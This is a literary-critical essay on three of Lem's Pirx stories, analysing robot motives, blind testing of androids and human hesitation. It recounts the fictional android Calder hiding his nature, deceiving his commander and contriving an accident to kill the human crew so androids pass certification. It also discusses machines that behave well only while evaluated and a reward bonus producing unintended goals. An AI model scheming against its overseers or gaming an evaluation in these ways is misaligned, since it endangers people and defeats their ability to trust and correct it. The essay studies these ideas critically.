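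The method becomes less reliable when the answer depends on who is choosing. Nobody knows what a damaged Setaur wants or how much it perceives, so Pirx has to fill the gaps with his own motives. Wrongly expecting an attack is the safer mistake, since he would only take cover for nothing, whereas wrongly expecting mercy would get him killed. But expecting an attack is also dangerous, because a man who is sure that his opponent will attack has a reason to shoot first. If the Setaur could imagine itself in Pirx's place, it would find the same reason to shoot him, and the two might fire at each other even though both would rather have left.

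Pirx keeps measuring robots by a human standard, although engineers tell him he is wrong. Oramus argues that the success of this method proves that robots have "some pre-human personality". That doesn't follow, because a chess player can correctly predict a program's next move by supposing that it wants her queen, even if the program wants nothing. The method isn't a clear success in "The Hunt" either. Pirx was certain that he would attack in the Setaur's place, but the robot doesn't attack when it finally has him in front of it.

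### Three shots

Pirx comes face to face with the Setaur and holds his fire because he knows that the robot is much faster and that he would lose, not out of doubt or compassion. The Setaur doesn't fire either.

Then a laser beam from another team of hunters' vehicle hits a rock next to Pirx. The Setaur fires at the vehicle and hits it. Pirx then fires and destroys the Setaur. He could not have won a duel with it, but the robot has just aimed at the vehicle instead of him, and afterwards it hesitates.

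Pirx later learns that the men in the vehicle had not seen the Setaur. They had mistaken him for the robot and aimed at him.

Mistaking Pirx for the Setaur was easy. The men were looking for the robot, a figure in a spacesuit looks less human than a man in ordinary clothes, and waiting to make sure could have killed them if it had been the Setaur. People who hunt deer sometimes shoot each other for similar reasons. But the men had set out to destroy a machine because it fired without telling friend from enemy, and now they had done the same. A human in the loop decided to fire and got it wrong. Pirx survived partly because the men also missed.

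Zipp (2013) attributes the mishaps in the later stories mainly to "human foibles and a misplaced confidence in technology". Both appear here, since the owners trusted the robot's robust brain and the hunters relied on their own eyes.

### Was the robot defending Pirx?

Pirx concludes that the Setaur saved him deliberately. The robot could still reason well enough to tell that the beam was meant for him. Since the hunters were shooting at him, it would have inferred that he wasn't one of them, taken him for an ally, fired on his attackers and spared him.

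Several readers accept some version of this. Jarzębski, who thinks human traits destroy Lem's robots in general, says the Setaur dies because it hesitates, seeing an ally in Pirx. Oramus writes in the 2006 essay that the robot "probably" acts intentionally. The publisher's blurb for *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, reproduced on PaperBackSwap, mentions a robot that "comes to grief by developing a human trait: gratitude". This is most likely the Setaur, though the blurb doesn't name the story. The Kirkus reviewer saw only a "close encounter with a berserk mining robot" and found the story rather thin on ideas.

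A much simpler explanation of the second shot is that the Setaur had a rule to strike back at whatever fired a laser near it. Pirx was standing in front of it, so a beam that hit the rock beside him would have looked much like a near miss on the robot. In that case the Setaur was defending itself, and Pirx benefited by accident. A rule for dealing with the most urgent threat would give the same result, because a vehicle that has just fired is more dangerous than a man who hasn't.

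Even the hunters' assumption that the robot fires at whatever moves explains part of the scene. Pirx didn't dare to raise his weapon, so he was probably keeping still, which could be why the Setaur left him alone at first.

These accounts don't explain well the moment after the robot fires at the vehicle. Pirx has to move to shoot, and the Setaur, which is far quicker and has every chance to kill him, does nothing. This is the best evidence for Pirx's view, though there are possible mechanical explanations. The laser may have needed time to recharge or swing back, or what was left of the brain may have been slow to settle on its next target. Pirx sees hesitation, and in it "something so uncannily familiar, so human, that he felt a lump in his throat". The Polish sentence, which Oramus quotes, describes that something only as uncannily human. The English version adds "familiar", which makes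 the robot seem a little closer to Pirx than Lem did.

It would have been easier to tell whether the Setaur was returning fire or protecting Pirx if the men had shot at him while the robot was far away. A robot that was only returning fire would then have had little reason to react, but one protecting an ally would still have had a reason. Lem puts Pirx and the Setaur side by side, so the robot's shot fits both explanations.

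In the Pirx story, Lem puts readers among the hunters, who can't know what the robot perceives. He may well have done this deliberately, because he had already written a chase from the hunted machine's point of view. Przekrój's *A Typescript Found in a Folder* introduces that earlier, separate tale, also called "The Hunt", which Lem seems to have set aside and forgotten.

If Pirx is right, the Setaur did better than the men in the vehicle, since it knew which figure was the man and whom the beam was meant for. But it wrongly believed he was on its side. Pirx had come to destroy it and held his fire only because he expected to lose, so any gratitude the robot felt was for restraint that came from fear.

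For this reason Oramus's comparison with the film *Blade Runner* (1982) is only partly convincing. She says that Roy, the leader of the runaway androids, saves the life of the man who hunts them out of empathy and a longing to be human. Roy knows he is saving a hunter, whereas the Setaur, on Pirx's account, doesn't realise that the man it saves is one. Its behaviour is closer to a sound deduction from a false premise, which the other hunters supplied by shooting at one of their own.

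### Pirx's remorse

Pirx feels remorse for two possible reasons. One is that he killed the creature that had just saved him, which depends on his being right about its motives. The other is that the Setaur was damaged and cornered. Oramus writes that Pirx is ashamed "to have killed somebody so handicapped", and this shame would remain even if the robot had only been returning fire.

Neither reason shows that he was wrong to shoot. He didn't yet know whom the men had been aiming at. Even if he had, the Setaur would have threatened everyone else on the Moon, and the truce, if there was one, covered only him. He was part of the misunderstanding that destroyed the Setaur, and a decent person can regret that without being guilty of it, much as a careful driver regrets hitting a child who ran into the road.

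Critics disagree about whether a machine can be wronged. Kandel, who translated the story, argues in his introduction to *Mortal Engines* that a conscious machine should be as inviolable as a conscious man, since "it possesses the exact same moral rights". Rothfork (1984), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, objects that a machine has no unconscious and no bodily life, so its purposes must come from outside as explicit directions. On his view, it can't be enslaved or murdered.

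Rothfork is mainly describing Lem's robot fables, and his description doesn't fit the Setaur well. Nobody directed it to fight people. Its aggression came from its meteor-damaged brain, and if it did take Pirx for an ally, nobody had directed that either. But acting without orders doesn't show that the Setaur had a purpose, since a jammed machine that crushes its operator also does something nobody ordered. Kandel's principle wouldn't condemn Pirx in any case, because it gives a conscious robot the rights of a man, and people may use force to stop a man who is shooting at everyone in sight.

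The principle bears on what the hunters owed the Setaur before the last minute. If a miner with a head injury had barricaded himself in with a laser, his rescuers would have looked for a way to disarm him or waited until the laser ran out of power. Destroying a robot seems the obvious course, and the hunters would feel a need to look for another only if they believed the Setaur was somebody. Pirx comes to believe something like this only after he has shot it, when he can no longer ask it what it had meant to do.

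## "The Accident": a robot that falls from a cliff it need not have climbed

Aniel, the robot in "The Accident", can also no longer be questioned by the time Pirx starts to wonder about its motives. A meteor had damaged the Setaur's brain, but Aniel has no known injury and threatens nobody. It goes out on a routine errand, climbs a rock face and falls.

As Zipp notes, this 1965 story is the only one in the series set beyond the solar system. In *Wyciągnięta otwarcie ręka* ("The Open Hand Held Out"), a Polish study of the story's landscape, Maciej Dajnowski (2010) remarks that Pirx would have to live for several generations to take part in both this adventure and "The Hunt", whose ships could hardly reach another star.

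Pirx is one of three men who have spent nearly fifty days surveying the planet, and the other two are feuding. The air is thin but breathable, there is no advanced life, and little happens. The only attraction is a mountain range like the Alps or the Tatras, but the expedition's rules strictly forbid climbing for pleasure.

Aniel does the legwork. It weighs a quarter of a tonne and has human proportions, steel hydraulic muscles and a brain that its makers grew slowly from single crystals. In theory it is indestructible. Lem avoids the word "android" and calls such machines *nonlinears*, meaning robots so complex that they have something like a personality.

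In the last hours of the mission, Aniel fails to return from taking measurements at a rocky ridge. The men set out before dawn and follow its trail over glacial rubble to the foot of the rock. Pirx starts up the face on a rope, following the robot's route past overhangs, awkward pillars and clefts too wide to jump. Aniel had climbed it without equipment. The searchers eventually find its smashed body.

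Pirx concludes that Aniel climbed because it wanted to. In a passage that Dajnowski quotes, Pirx reflects that the robot was more like its makers than they were ready to admit. They had built it to solve hard problems, that is, to play, and on the mountain it found an unusually good game with the highest possible stake.

### Other ways to explain the climb

Nobody saw Aniel climb or fall. The fall is easier to explain than the climb, because a hold that supports an eighty-kilogram man may break under a robot three times as heavy. Aniel also had no rope or partner. Even a sound machine could have fallen there, so the wreck isn't evidence that anything had gone wrong with the robot beforehand.

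Aniel's limbs and balance must have been working, because it got far up a face that Pirx, who has climbed before, finds hard with a rope. But the part of its brain that decided what to do next may still have failed, just as the Setaur lost its judgment and went on shooting as well as ever.

The robot might have reached the lower rocks through bad route-finding and then been unable to get back, as happens to people, since climbing down is often harder than climbing up. But Pirx can see the main difficulties from below. As the light improves, he works out possible routes and worries about the largest overhang, whose dark underside shines with damp or ice. A robot whose job was to measure mountains ought to have noticed it too.

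A shortcut would be a more interesting mistake. Aniel may have chosen the most direct route and given little weight to the danger because its makers considered it indestructible. It would then have climbed the face deliberately and skilfully, but without any interest in climbing itself. To rule this out, Pirx would need to find a place on the rock where Aniel could have chosen between an easy way off and a harder way up. If it took the harder way there, it was neither stuck nor saving time.

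It is less likely that the robot climbed because it took an order too literally. An instruction to survey the ridge might have sent a very literal machine up it, but the machine would have had no reason to choose a difficult route over an easy one. The quoted passages also contain no order that required a reading from the middle of a rock face. The ban on climbing doesn't settle the question, because it concerned the men's amusements, and a literal-minded robot could reasonably have thought that it did not apply.

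The publisher's blurb on PaperBackSwap describes a robot, probably Aniel, "so affected by the example of his human" companions that it comes to grief. But the companions were not allowed to climb, so they can hardly have set that example on this planet. At most, Aniel could have overheard them talking about the mountains, which tempted others besides Pirx.

So the evidence rules out a breakdown of the robot's body and makes blind wandering and literal obedience unlikely. Aniel may still have misjudged the risk and taken a shortcut, or had a fault in whatever set its aims. Pirx has fairly good reason to think that Aniel chose its way up the rock, but much less reason to think that it did so to test itself. It was reasonable for the Kirkus Reviews reviewer to write that the robot had "inexplicably cut loose to go mountain climbing".

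### Climbing in the robot's tracks

According to Dajnowski, Pirx understands the robot through empathy, which grows out of what he feels in his own body as he climbs, rather than through deduction or confirmed facts.

Dajnowski shows how carefully Lem prepares this. Lem leaves the station, where the story opens, undescribed and saves his descriptions for the mountains. Pirx can see little when the walk begins in the dark, so the landscape consists of cold air, gusts of wind, slabs that knock together and a foot that slips off a boulder. A pebble rolls away, and its echoes sound as if somebody were waking up. Even after sunrise, the peak breaks up into ledges, chimneys and cracks as the men approach, and finally disappears behind its own lower slopes.

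Pirx also begins to treat the mountain as a person. He imagines that it is famous, with a history of attempts and defeats, and finds it strange that it is not. He feels that the rock is challenging him, then decides that it is more like an open hand held out to him, which he must take. Dajnowski compares this with the Romantic idea of the sublime. For Kant and Schiller, seeing something vast and wild makes people aware of their own freedom, because they discover that nature can overwhelm their senses but can't determine what they do. On this reading, Pirx climbs to find out what he is capable of, and the search allows him to do so.

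Once Pirx is on the rock, Lem writes mostly about muscles, breath and footholds. Techniques Pirx thought he had forgotten come back to him, and at times he does better to let his body choose the holds than to think about them. He relied on the same kind of skill in "The Test", when his hand pulled the lever before he had found a reason. Here it makes him think that Aniel must have felt as he does. The cracks and ledges lie within reach of human arms and legs, as if somebody had arranged them for that shape of body, which Aniel shared. Dajnowski thinks Pirx recognises the robot as his other self at this moment.

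Dajnowski's point about bodies explains why the engineers might miss what Pirx notices. They had tried to make Aniel's mind unlike a human one, but they had given it human arms and legs, so a wall that looks climbable to a man would have looked climbable to Aniel too. A robot on caterpillar tracks, however clever, would have seen the wall only as an obstacle.

But it doesn't follow that Aniel enjoyed the climb. If a wall has only one usable series of holds, everyone who climbs it will make much the same movements, whether for pleasure, to escape a flood or on orders. Pirx can tell from the rock how Aniel moved, but he supplies the motive himself, after fifty days of wanting to climb these mountains and not being allowed to. He had misjudged the Setaur in the same way, and saw his mistake from how the robot behaved. No later event could test his judgment of Aniel.

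Pirx's guess is still better than a random projection. Few people would climb an unknown face alone and without a rope unless the climb itself attracted them, and Aniel's makers designed it to look for solutions to difficult problems. If the mountain attracted any machine, it would be one like Aniel. That makes the explanation plausible, but to Pirx it seems obvious.

### More intelligence than the job needs

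Oramus observes that Lem's robots usually have "intellectual powers beyond a necessary minimum", because they must cope with complicated and unpredictable situations. Aniel needs very little intelligence to take measurements, but on an unexplored planet it must cross ground that no programmer has seen. Its makers can't write instructions for every landslide and crevasse, so they build a robot that can work out what to do, and on most days it has far more ability than it uses.

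Spare ability alone doesn't give a machine new aims. A pocket calculator that can multiply ten-digit numbers doesn't look for more numbers to multiply when its owner has finished his accounts. To climb the cliff, the robot must also tend to use its spare ability, and Pirx thinks its makers gave it that tendency when they built it to solve hard problems.

An invented scoring system shows how this could happen without any spark of life. Suppose Aniel earns ten points for finishing a survey, and its makers add one point for every unfamiliar obstacle it gets past, so that it will try new methods instead of stopping at the first surprise. A fall that wrecks it loses it a hundred points. Once the survey is complete, walking home earns nothing more, but the rock face offers twelve unfamiliar obstacles. If the robot puts its risk of a fatal fall at 5 per cent, the climb has an expected score of 12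 − 5 = 7 points and it goes up, but at 30 per cent the expected score is 12 − 30 = −18 points and it goes home.

Nobody told this robot to climb mountains. It climbs because of a small bonus that makes sense on a survey and starts to matter only when the survey is done and there is a cliff nearby. The example also suggests that Pirx's explanation and the shortcut theory may be partly compatible. Aniel may have been drawn to obstacles and also underestimated the danger, and the belief that it was indestructible would explain the underestimate.

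Lem describes no scoring system, and Pirx would probably dislike this one because it explains the climb but not whether Aniel enjoyed anything. Still, it makes sense of his remark about play, since the robot with the bonus, like people playing a game, takes on difficulties it could have avoided.

According to Oramus's summary, Jarzębski says that Aniel perishes because it tries to prove itself an alpinist, much as pride undoes Calder in "The Inquest". Yet Pirx has the same urge, climbs the same rock and survives. Unlike Aniel, he has a rope and a sensible climber's fear of heights, and nobody has told him that he is indestructible. These differences may have killed Aniel, even if its likeness to people led it to climb.

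### "A very clever but none the less nasty trick"

The makers of the nonlinears knew that such complex brains might develop in unwanted directions and built in blocks to prevent it. Oramus calls these "blockades maiming their spiritual development", and Pirx calls them "a very clever but none the less nasty trick".

These blocks are clever because they give the owner an adaptable robot without the inconvenience of one with its own wishes. They are also hard to get right, because the more freedom a robot has in how it carries out its orders, the harder it is to keep it from adopting new goals. A block on particular activities covers only what the makers have thought of, and few people would think to forbid a surveying robot from mountaineering. If the makers blocked everything outside its orders, Aniel would stop at the first washed-out path, because no order mentions the detour.

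Whether these blocks are nasty depends on how they work. If a block keeps the robot from ever forming a wish, it is hard to say whom it injures, and it may be no worse than a governor that limits an engine's speed. If the robot forms the wish and finds that it can't act on it, the makers have created something like a prisoner who doesn't know why he can't leave. Pirx seems to suspect the second. Neither he nor the makers can know, because the two kinds of block would look the same from outside.

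The expedition also forbids its men to climb, and for fifty days Pirx obeys while he looks at the mountains. Unlike the robot, he knows the rule, understands the reason for it and can break it when he thinks he has a better reason, which he does as soon as a search gives him the chance. He risks his life on the rock for a robot that is probably already a wreck, which, like the robot's climb, is an aim nobody assigned.

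### Taking the robot's side

Oramus reports that Pirx prefers Aniel's company to that of his quarrelling colleagues. As he falls asleep one night, he imagines how hard it must be for robots to put up with their masters, and he daydreams about helping the machines revolt. In the morning he is ashamed of this childishness, but he still believes that the best way to judge a man's morals is to watch how he treats robots.

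This test has some merit because a robot like Aniel can't complain, resign or hit back, so a man who is considerate to it isn't acting out of fear or for advantage. The test would work even if the robot felt nothing, because it concerns the man's habits. Oramus compares Hoffmann's tale "The Sandman", in which a man falls in love with a doll and treats her kindly or cruelly on a whim, so that she becomes "a mirror to his real moral self".

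The test can also mislead. A decent man may be brusque with robots because he is convinced they are machines, and a sentimental man may be kind to his robot but treat people badly. Pirx also applies the test to two people who have irritated him for weeks. His own record by this standard is mixed, since he sent Terminus for scrap and shot the Setaur, although he felt bad about both.

Pirx's affection for Aniel also gives him a reason to believe that the robot chose to climb, since that makes its end almost heroic and a breakdown would make it meaningless. His longing for the mountains pushes him the same way. He may still be right, but his feeling of certainty is weaker evidence than it would be from a man who had been indifferent to Aniel and bored by climbing.

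### What Pirx keeps to himself

Pirx seems to keep his explanation to himself, though some summaries of the story say his companions hear it and reject it. Dajnowski, who cites the text by page, writes that Pirx's conclusions remain hidden from the other members of the expedition and matter only to him. He adds that the conclusions would be unacceptable to intellectronics, Lem's word for the engineering of artificial minds, which may be why some summaries describe a rejection. Oramus likewise writes that "only Pirx intuitively knows" why Aniel climbed.

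Pirx's silence is understandable, since he has no proof, his colleagues would turn any remark into another quarrel, and he was already embarrassed by his own daydreams about robots. But if other expeditions use robots of Aniel's kind, sooner or later another one will probably finish its work near a cliff, climb it and fall, and its owners will also blame chance. Pirx could have given the makers something to investigate by reporting the climb without mentioning play.

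They would probably have responded by installing another block.

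## "The Inquest": a secret trial of android crew members

By the time of "The Inquest" (1968), engineers have built nonlinears that, unlike Aniel on the earlier expedition, can pass for people. TV Tropes notes that only a medical examination would expose one. A space corporation wants to know whether these androids are fit to serve as astronauts, so it hires Pirx, now an experienced commander, to evaluate them on a flight to Saturn with a crew of humans and androids. The flight ends in an accident, and Pirx has to answer for it in court.

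### A blind trial

Pirx must judge the abilities of everyone on board without knowing who is human, which researchers call a blind assessment. Some orchestras similarly hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury can hear the musicians but not see them. As Oramus explains, Pirx's judgment will qualify or disqualify the androids.

Pirx needs such a screen more than most commanders do. These machines could take the jobs of human pilots like him. But he also shot the Setaur and regretted it, and on Aniel's planet he daydreamed about helping robots revolt. If he knew which crew members were nonlinears, he might judge them too harshly out of loyalty to his profession or too leniently out of guilt, and he probably couldn't tell which he was doing.

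TV Tropes says that the organisers pick Pirx for his common sense. He is a sensible choice if they want to know how a crew works together, which an engineer measuring reaction times might overlook. Jarzębski, whom Oramus quotes, says that Pirx succeeds where teams of specialists have failed, but by chance and by "an extraordinary intuition". This makes him a slightly odd person to grade the corporation's machines, since nobody could have planned or repeated his own best results.

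Pirx went through a secret test as a cadet. In "The Inquest" he is the examiner, but he knows less than the crew members he examines, since each of them knows at least whether he is human or an android.

The trial's design has a serious weakness because the candidates know that Pirx is assessing them and stand to gain or lose by his decision. A blind trial of a medicine works partly because the pill has no stake in the result. A human officer who fears for his job might behave better than usual, or try to make the nonlinears look bad. A nonlinear that wants the certificate has a strong reason to behave well until the ship is home, whatever it would do on later flights.

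The trial is also very short. Suppose a model of android endangers its crew on one flight in fifty. A commander who tested it on one flight would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would then probably recommend it. He would need about 150 uneventful flights to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in fifty. One trip to Saturn can show that a nonlinear does the daily work well, which nobody seriously doubted, but it can hardly show that the machine is safe.

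The secrecy is also dangerous. A commander ought to know what his crew can endure, because he may have to order something that will hurt them. On this ship some officers can survive an acceleration that would kill the others, and the organisers have deliberately not told Pirx which ones.

### What the crew members tell him

The secrecy breaks down during the voyage, as several crew members privately tell Pirx what they are or what they suspect about the others. Their accounts contradict one another. He also receives an anonymous letter whose writer poses as a nonlinear and expresses contempt for human beings. Burns, one of the crew, says openly that he is a nonlinear and describes what his kind lacks.

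The value of each statement Pirx is given depends on whether nonlinears can lie, and according to TV Tropes the story leaves that unclear.

If nonlinears can't lie, anybody who says "I am human" must be telling the truth. Burns's confession to being a nonlinear would prove much less, since a man could still pretend to be a machine. If nonlinears can lie, a claim to be human is nearly worthless, because any nonlinear that wanted to stay hidden would make it. Burns's confession would then be fairly good evidence, because few people have a motive to make a false one.

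Some invented figures show how large the difference is. Suppose that half the crew are nonlinears, and that nonlinears and humans are equally likely to tell the commander they are human. Pirx learns nothing from such a claim, because the speaker still has an even chance of being a machine. Now suppose that one nonlinear in ten would admit what it is, while one human in fifty would pretend to be a nonlinear. Someone who claims to be a nonlinear is then telling the truth five times out of six. Pirx could accept the admission as a working assumption, but he couldn't disqualify a whole class of machines because of it.

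The letter is harder to use than Burns's confession because it has no known author. A nonlinear may have written it out of sincere contempt, but a human who wanted the machines to fail the trial could have written the same letter to turn Pirx against them. Even if a nonlinear did write it, Pirx would know only that one of them despises people, not which one, and he would still have to work beside all of them.

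Contempt is also strange in such a machine. According to TV Tropes, the two nonlinears Pirx meets claim to have no emotional life, although he hears pride in the way they say so. As with the robots in the earlier stories, Pirx's impression is the only evidence we have. He may be hearing pride in a flat statement of fact, since "I can do this and you can't" sounds boastful in almost any voice. But if he is right, the claim to have no emotions is false, and the machine either lied to him or doesn't know itself well.

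### What a nonlinear lacks

Burns's account of his own kind, the nonlinears, is the most useful thing anyone tells Pirx. According to TV Tropes, they lack intuition and can't pick out what is relevant in large amounts of data or find approximate solutions, because these abilities all depend on creativity, which they don't have.

A machine with an excellent memory and a fast brain can still have trouble judging what is relevant. Suppose something goes wrong on a ship with a thousand instruments. An android officer who can read them all in a second still has to decide which few matter, and if he checks every pair of readings for a connection, he has almost half a million pairs to consider. An experienced engineer smells something hot and goes to the pump. She may be wrong, but she has started in a likely place without considering most of the others.

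Approximation is a similar skill. A rough estimate would have caught the computer's mistake about Pirx's orbit in "The Test". A nonlinear with complete data would have got the exact answer at once, but it has difficulty when the data are incomplete and it must settle for a good enough answer.

This description seems to offer Pirx a test, though an unreliable one. He could give his officers a problem with half the figures missing and see who makes a reasonable guess. But people differ a great deal in how well they guess, and some good officers refuse to guess on principle. A nonlinear could also work out a precise answer from assumed figures, round it off and present it as a hunch. Pirx would need to catch it when it had no time to disguise its method, and creating such a situation on a spaceship is dangerous.

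His other tests and questions fail too. The makers built these machines to pass for people and have probably thought of any question he can prepare. Watching for mistakes doesn't help, because a nonlinear can make one on purpose and a careful man may make none for weeks. A medical examination would show who is human, but it would end the blind trial he has agreed to conduct.

Kirkus Reviews called the story "a choppy and overinvolved Turing test". The test is named after the English mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The comparison fits the middle of the story, but the corporation asked Pirx to judge who is a good astronaut, and he doesn't need to know who is a machine to do that. The more he tries to unmask his officers, the less blind his assessment becomes, because a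 commander who thinks he has found the android will see everything it does in that light.

It is hard to blame Pirx, though. The letter gives him reason to think that somebody on board despises him, and finding out who it is has become a question of safety.

Pirx can't name an ability that people have and the machines lack that would decide the matter, so he asks himself what humanity consists of. The best answer he can find is that it may be the sum of our shortcomings, the distance between what we would like to be and what we manage to be. In that case, he thinks, he should stop comparing strengths and look for a situation in which human weakness does better than inhuman perfection. He doesn't know what such a situation would look like and has no means of bringing it about, but one of the nonlinears eventually creates it.

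### The accident at the rings

The nonlinear is Calder, an officer who has been hiding among the men. According to Oramus, he contrives an accident meant to kill all the humans and let the robots save the ship. The machines would then appear indispensable in space, and the corporation would have a result far more dramatic than any report Pirx could write.

The plan exploits the strongest argument for employing androids, their tolerance of high acceleration. At 20 g, acceleration presses an eighty-kilogram man into his seat as though he weighed 1.6 tonnes. His heart can't push blood to his brain and he can't fill his lungs. In "The Test", Pirx temporarily lost his sight at a much lower acceleration. A machine with no blood or lungs only has to be strong enough not to break, so an owner with an all-android crew could accelerate his ships much harder.

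A ship close to Saturn's rings may be able to escape only by accelerating hard. The rings consist of countless pieces of ice and rock, which would wreck a fast ship that ran into them. To use figures that are not Lem's, suppose a ship must move 100 kilometres sideways to miss an obstacle. At 4 g, which a trained crew lying in their seats can bear, this takes about 71 seconds. At 20 g it takes about 32 seconds, since five times the acceleration cuts the time by only a little more than half. If the ship has 71 seconds or more, everyone can live. If somebody wastes the first half-minute, only the harder manoeuvre will save the ship, and few people would survive half a minute of it.

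So Calder doesn't need to attack anybody. He needs a fault to occur at the right place and the ship to end up in a position where only a nonlinear can survive the way out. To outsiders, it would look as if the fault had killed the crew.

But Calder needs Pirx to give an order. If Calder chose a fatal acceleration himself, he would have to explain why he killed his commander and shipmates. If Pirx ordered it, Calder would only have obeyed, and the ship's records would confirm that. He needs the order even more if nonlinears can't lie, because he could then make only true statements at a later inquiry. He could truthfully say that he carried out his commander's order, without mentioning the only fact that mattered.

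Summaries of the story differ on what Pirx was supposed to order. In some, Calder manoeuvres Pirx into a position where the mission can succeed only if he gives a command that will kill the men. Oramus describes an accident from which the ship must be saved and says that getting Pirx to give orders was the most important part of the scheme, but she doesn't name the command.

The difference affects how we judge what Pirx does next. A commander who withholds an order needed only to complete the mission gives up a job to keep his crew alive, and almost everyone would approve. If the order was needed to save the ship, withholding it could let everyone die, including the nonlinears. Calder could have used either situation, but the emergency would have been the better trap, because a conscientious commander would find it much harder to withhold the order.

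At the worst moment of the crisis, Pirx neither gives the order nor refuses to give it. He says nothing because, according to Oramus, he does not know what to say. He hasn't seen through Calder's plan, and he isn't setting a trap of his own. Some readers attribute his silence to decency; they think he can't bring himself to give an order that would kill his men. The two explanations are compatible, since a man who can't bear to give the only available order may not know what to say.

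Calder has planned for a commander who gives orders. He could now ask for one, but this would take time and might make Pirx wonder why his pilot was so anxious to have it. He could do nothing, in which case the fault he arranged might destroy him along with the others. Or he could act without an order, and then the record would show that the deaths were his decision. An officer with no plot to protect could simply have tried to get everybody out alive.

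Calder improvises badly, making one mistake after another until he is destroyed. The human pilots fly the ship home. Culture.pl, whose summary follows Marek Piestrak's film of the story, also says that the android's plan fails only because of the commander's indecision. TV Tropes similarly says that Pirx acted less "logically" than the robot expected.

For once, Pirx doesn't have a robot's destruction on his conscience, because Calder's own actions destroy him. TV Tropes notes that Pirx doesn't side with the robots here, despite his earlier daydream of an uprising. But he had imagined ill-treated servants rebelling, whereas Calder is an officer who tries to murder his shipmates to improve androids' job prospects.

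### Pirx in court

Back home, Pirx has to explain himself. According to TV Tropes, the United Nations in these stories supervises the most important space projects and has judicial power over them. The proceedings concern the accident, and Pirx is in an awkward position because he gave no order during it.

The case against Pirx would look strong to anyone who knew only the sequence of events. A fault developed near the rings, and Pirx, whose duty as commander was to decide, stayed silent. His pilot had to act alone, with no time to think. On this account, a capable officer was lost because Pirx froze.

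This account would also give Calder part of what he wanted. If the court accepted it, he would be remembered as a nonlinear pilot who did his best while his human commander failed. Even with Calder destroyed, the manufacturers could argue that the accident happened because a man was in charge, and that the next ship should have a nonlinear in command as well as at the controls.

To answer it, Pirx has to establish that the accident was contrived. Calder can't be questioned, and the best proof of his intention would have been an order from Pirx and the deaths it caused, but Pirx never gave the order. Because the plan failed, most of what it would have done is known only from Pirx's reconstruction, which also tells the reader what Calder wanted.

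The reconstruction is much better supported than Pirx's theory about why Aniel climbed the cliff. A loyal pilot would have played no part in causing the fault. When no order came, he would have asked for one or chosen the gentlest manoeuvre that might work, and he would have done this as competently as his other duties. A pilot whose plan required an order would not have known what to do without it. The plot therefore explains Calder's sudden incompetence, but so does Burns's admission that nonlinears are poor at acting on incomplete information. The fault is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of Calder's mind. Investigators could examine the ship after it came home, whereas Pirx had only marks on a rock face as evidence about Aniel.

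Calder's motives are less certain than his plan. Oramus reports Jarzębski's view that Calder combines a perfect, inhuman intellect with a human's imperfect pride and contempt. The contempt is easy to connect with the anonymous letter. But a machine without pride could have calculated the same plan if it had concluded that its kind would gain from certification and that a few men's lives didn't count. The plan would have been just as deadly to the men, and the court would have faced the same question about Pirx.

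Calder's crime doesn't quite settle the corporation's question about its androids. If Burns told the truth, there was at least one other nonlinear on board, and he had volunteered what he was and explained his own deficiencies to Pirx, who was to grade him. Nobody would ban human crews because one crew included a murderer. That comparison may understate the risk to passengers on the next ship, however, because people aren't mass-produced, and whatever produced Calder's contempt may be present in every machine of his model, including those that seem polite.

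## Whether hesitation really beats the machine in "The Inquest"

Pirx believes that his own hesitation saved the flight. Sobota (2022), in *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości* ("Stanisław Lem's Vision of the Future Human"), quotes the story's closing sentence in Polish. In it Pirx says that "my indecision, my sluggish decency", the human decency that Calder so despised, rescued the crew and ruined the android. Lem comes closer to stating a moral here than almost anywhere else in the series. But Pirx is generalising from one flight, on which several other things also had to go right.

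### The argument from weakness

Pirx had been looking for such a victory since the middle of the voyage, when he wondered whether humanity was only the sum of our shortcomings. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, quotes the passage where Pirx calls humanity "the abyss between our ideals and their realization". Pirx reasons that machines will win any contest of strengths, so people can win only through a shortcoming.

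A weakness can be useful. An electrical fuse protects a house because its thin wire melts before the rest of the circuit overheats. But an electrician picks a fuse to suit the circuit, whereas nobody chose how long Pirx would take to answer in an emergency. The delay that foiled Calder's plot might be much too long in a fire.

Burns, the nonlinear who admits what he is, has also given Pirx a reason to doubt the starting point. If nonlinears lack intuition and can't settle for rough answers, people are better at two things that any commander would call strengths. Yet Pirx looks for a situation that rewards a defect when he could have looked for one that rewards a good guess, perhaps because he doesn't think of guessing as an ability.

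Lem published a much harsher view of human defects in the same year, 1968, in his novel *His Master's Voice*. Its narrator, the mathematician Hogarth, compares humanity to a hunchback who doesn't know that people can live without a hump. For thousands of years the hunchback has searched his hump for signs of a higher necessity, and he will accept any explanation except that it is an accident and serves no purpose. Sobota, who quotes the passage, notes that Lem admitted in letters that Hogarth spoke for him. Pirx does something similar when he discovers a purpose for his slowness. The two views don't flatly contradict each other, because an accidental defect can sometimes be useful without being worth having.

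Sobota himself reads "The Inquest" as an early case of what he calls Lem's "anthropology of deficiencies", in which people are defined by what they lack. They have no claws, so they make bows and rifles, and they strengthen their mediocre senses with instruments. Their deficiencies help them by driving them to invent remedies. Pirx's silence doesn't fit this pattern well, since he does nothing to remedy it. The nonlinears fit better, because people who can't survive high acceleration have built officers who can.

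In his search, Pirx also concedes something to Calder. Sobota and Oramus attribute the anonymous letter to the android, who is convinced of his own superiority and regards the rule of androids over their makers as a historical necessity. Pirx privately calls him an "electronic Genghis Khan", and Sobota sees in the letter the Nazi idea of the superman, which Lem knew from the German occupation. By this logic, whoever performs better deserves to take over. If Pirx replies only that slow people sometimes win, he accepts that principle and disputes only who performs better. But the men aboard would have been worth no less if Calder's plan had succeeded and killed them.

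### Why Pirx keeps silent

Pirx might have kept silent out of decency, because he didn't know what to say, or as a tactic against Calder. Some readers would attribute it all to luck, but luck can explain only why the silence worked.

Pirx himself credits decency in the closing sentence, and Sobota's account of the trap supports him. Sobota describes a classic moral dilemma in which every choice leads to deaths, and only human ones.

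But decency doesn't usually keep a man from speaking. Pirx could have told Calder to keep the acceleration to what the men could stand, or asked him what choices remained, and either would have been decent. If delay could destroy the ship, his silence also endangered the men he wanted to spare. According to SF Encyclopedia, "ethical and aesthetic insight", rather than hardware or power, redeems Lem's heroes. Pirx may reach such an insight when he looks back on the flight, but during the crisis he seems to have none that he can turn into an instruction.

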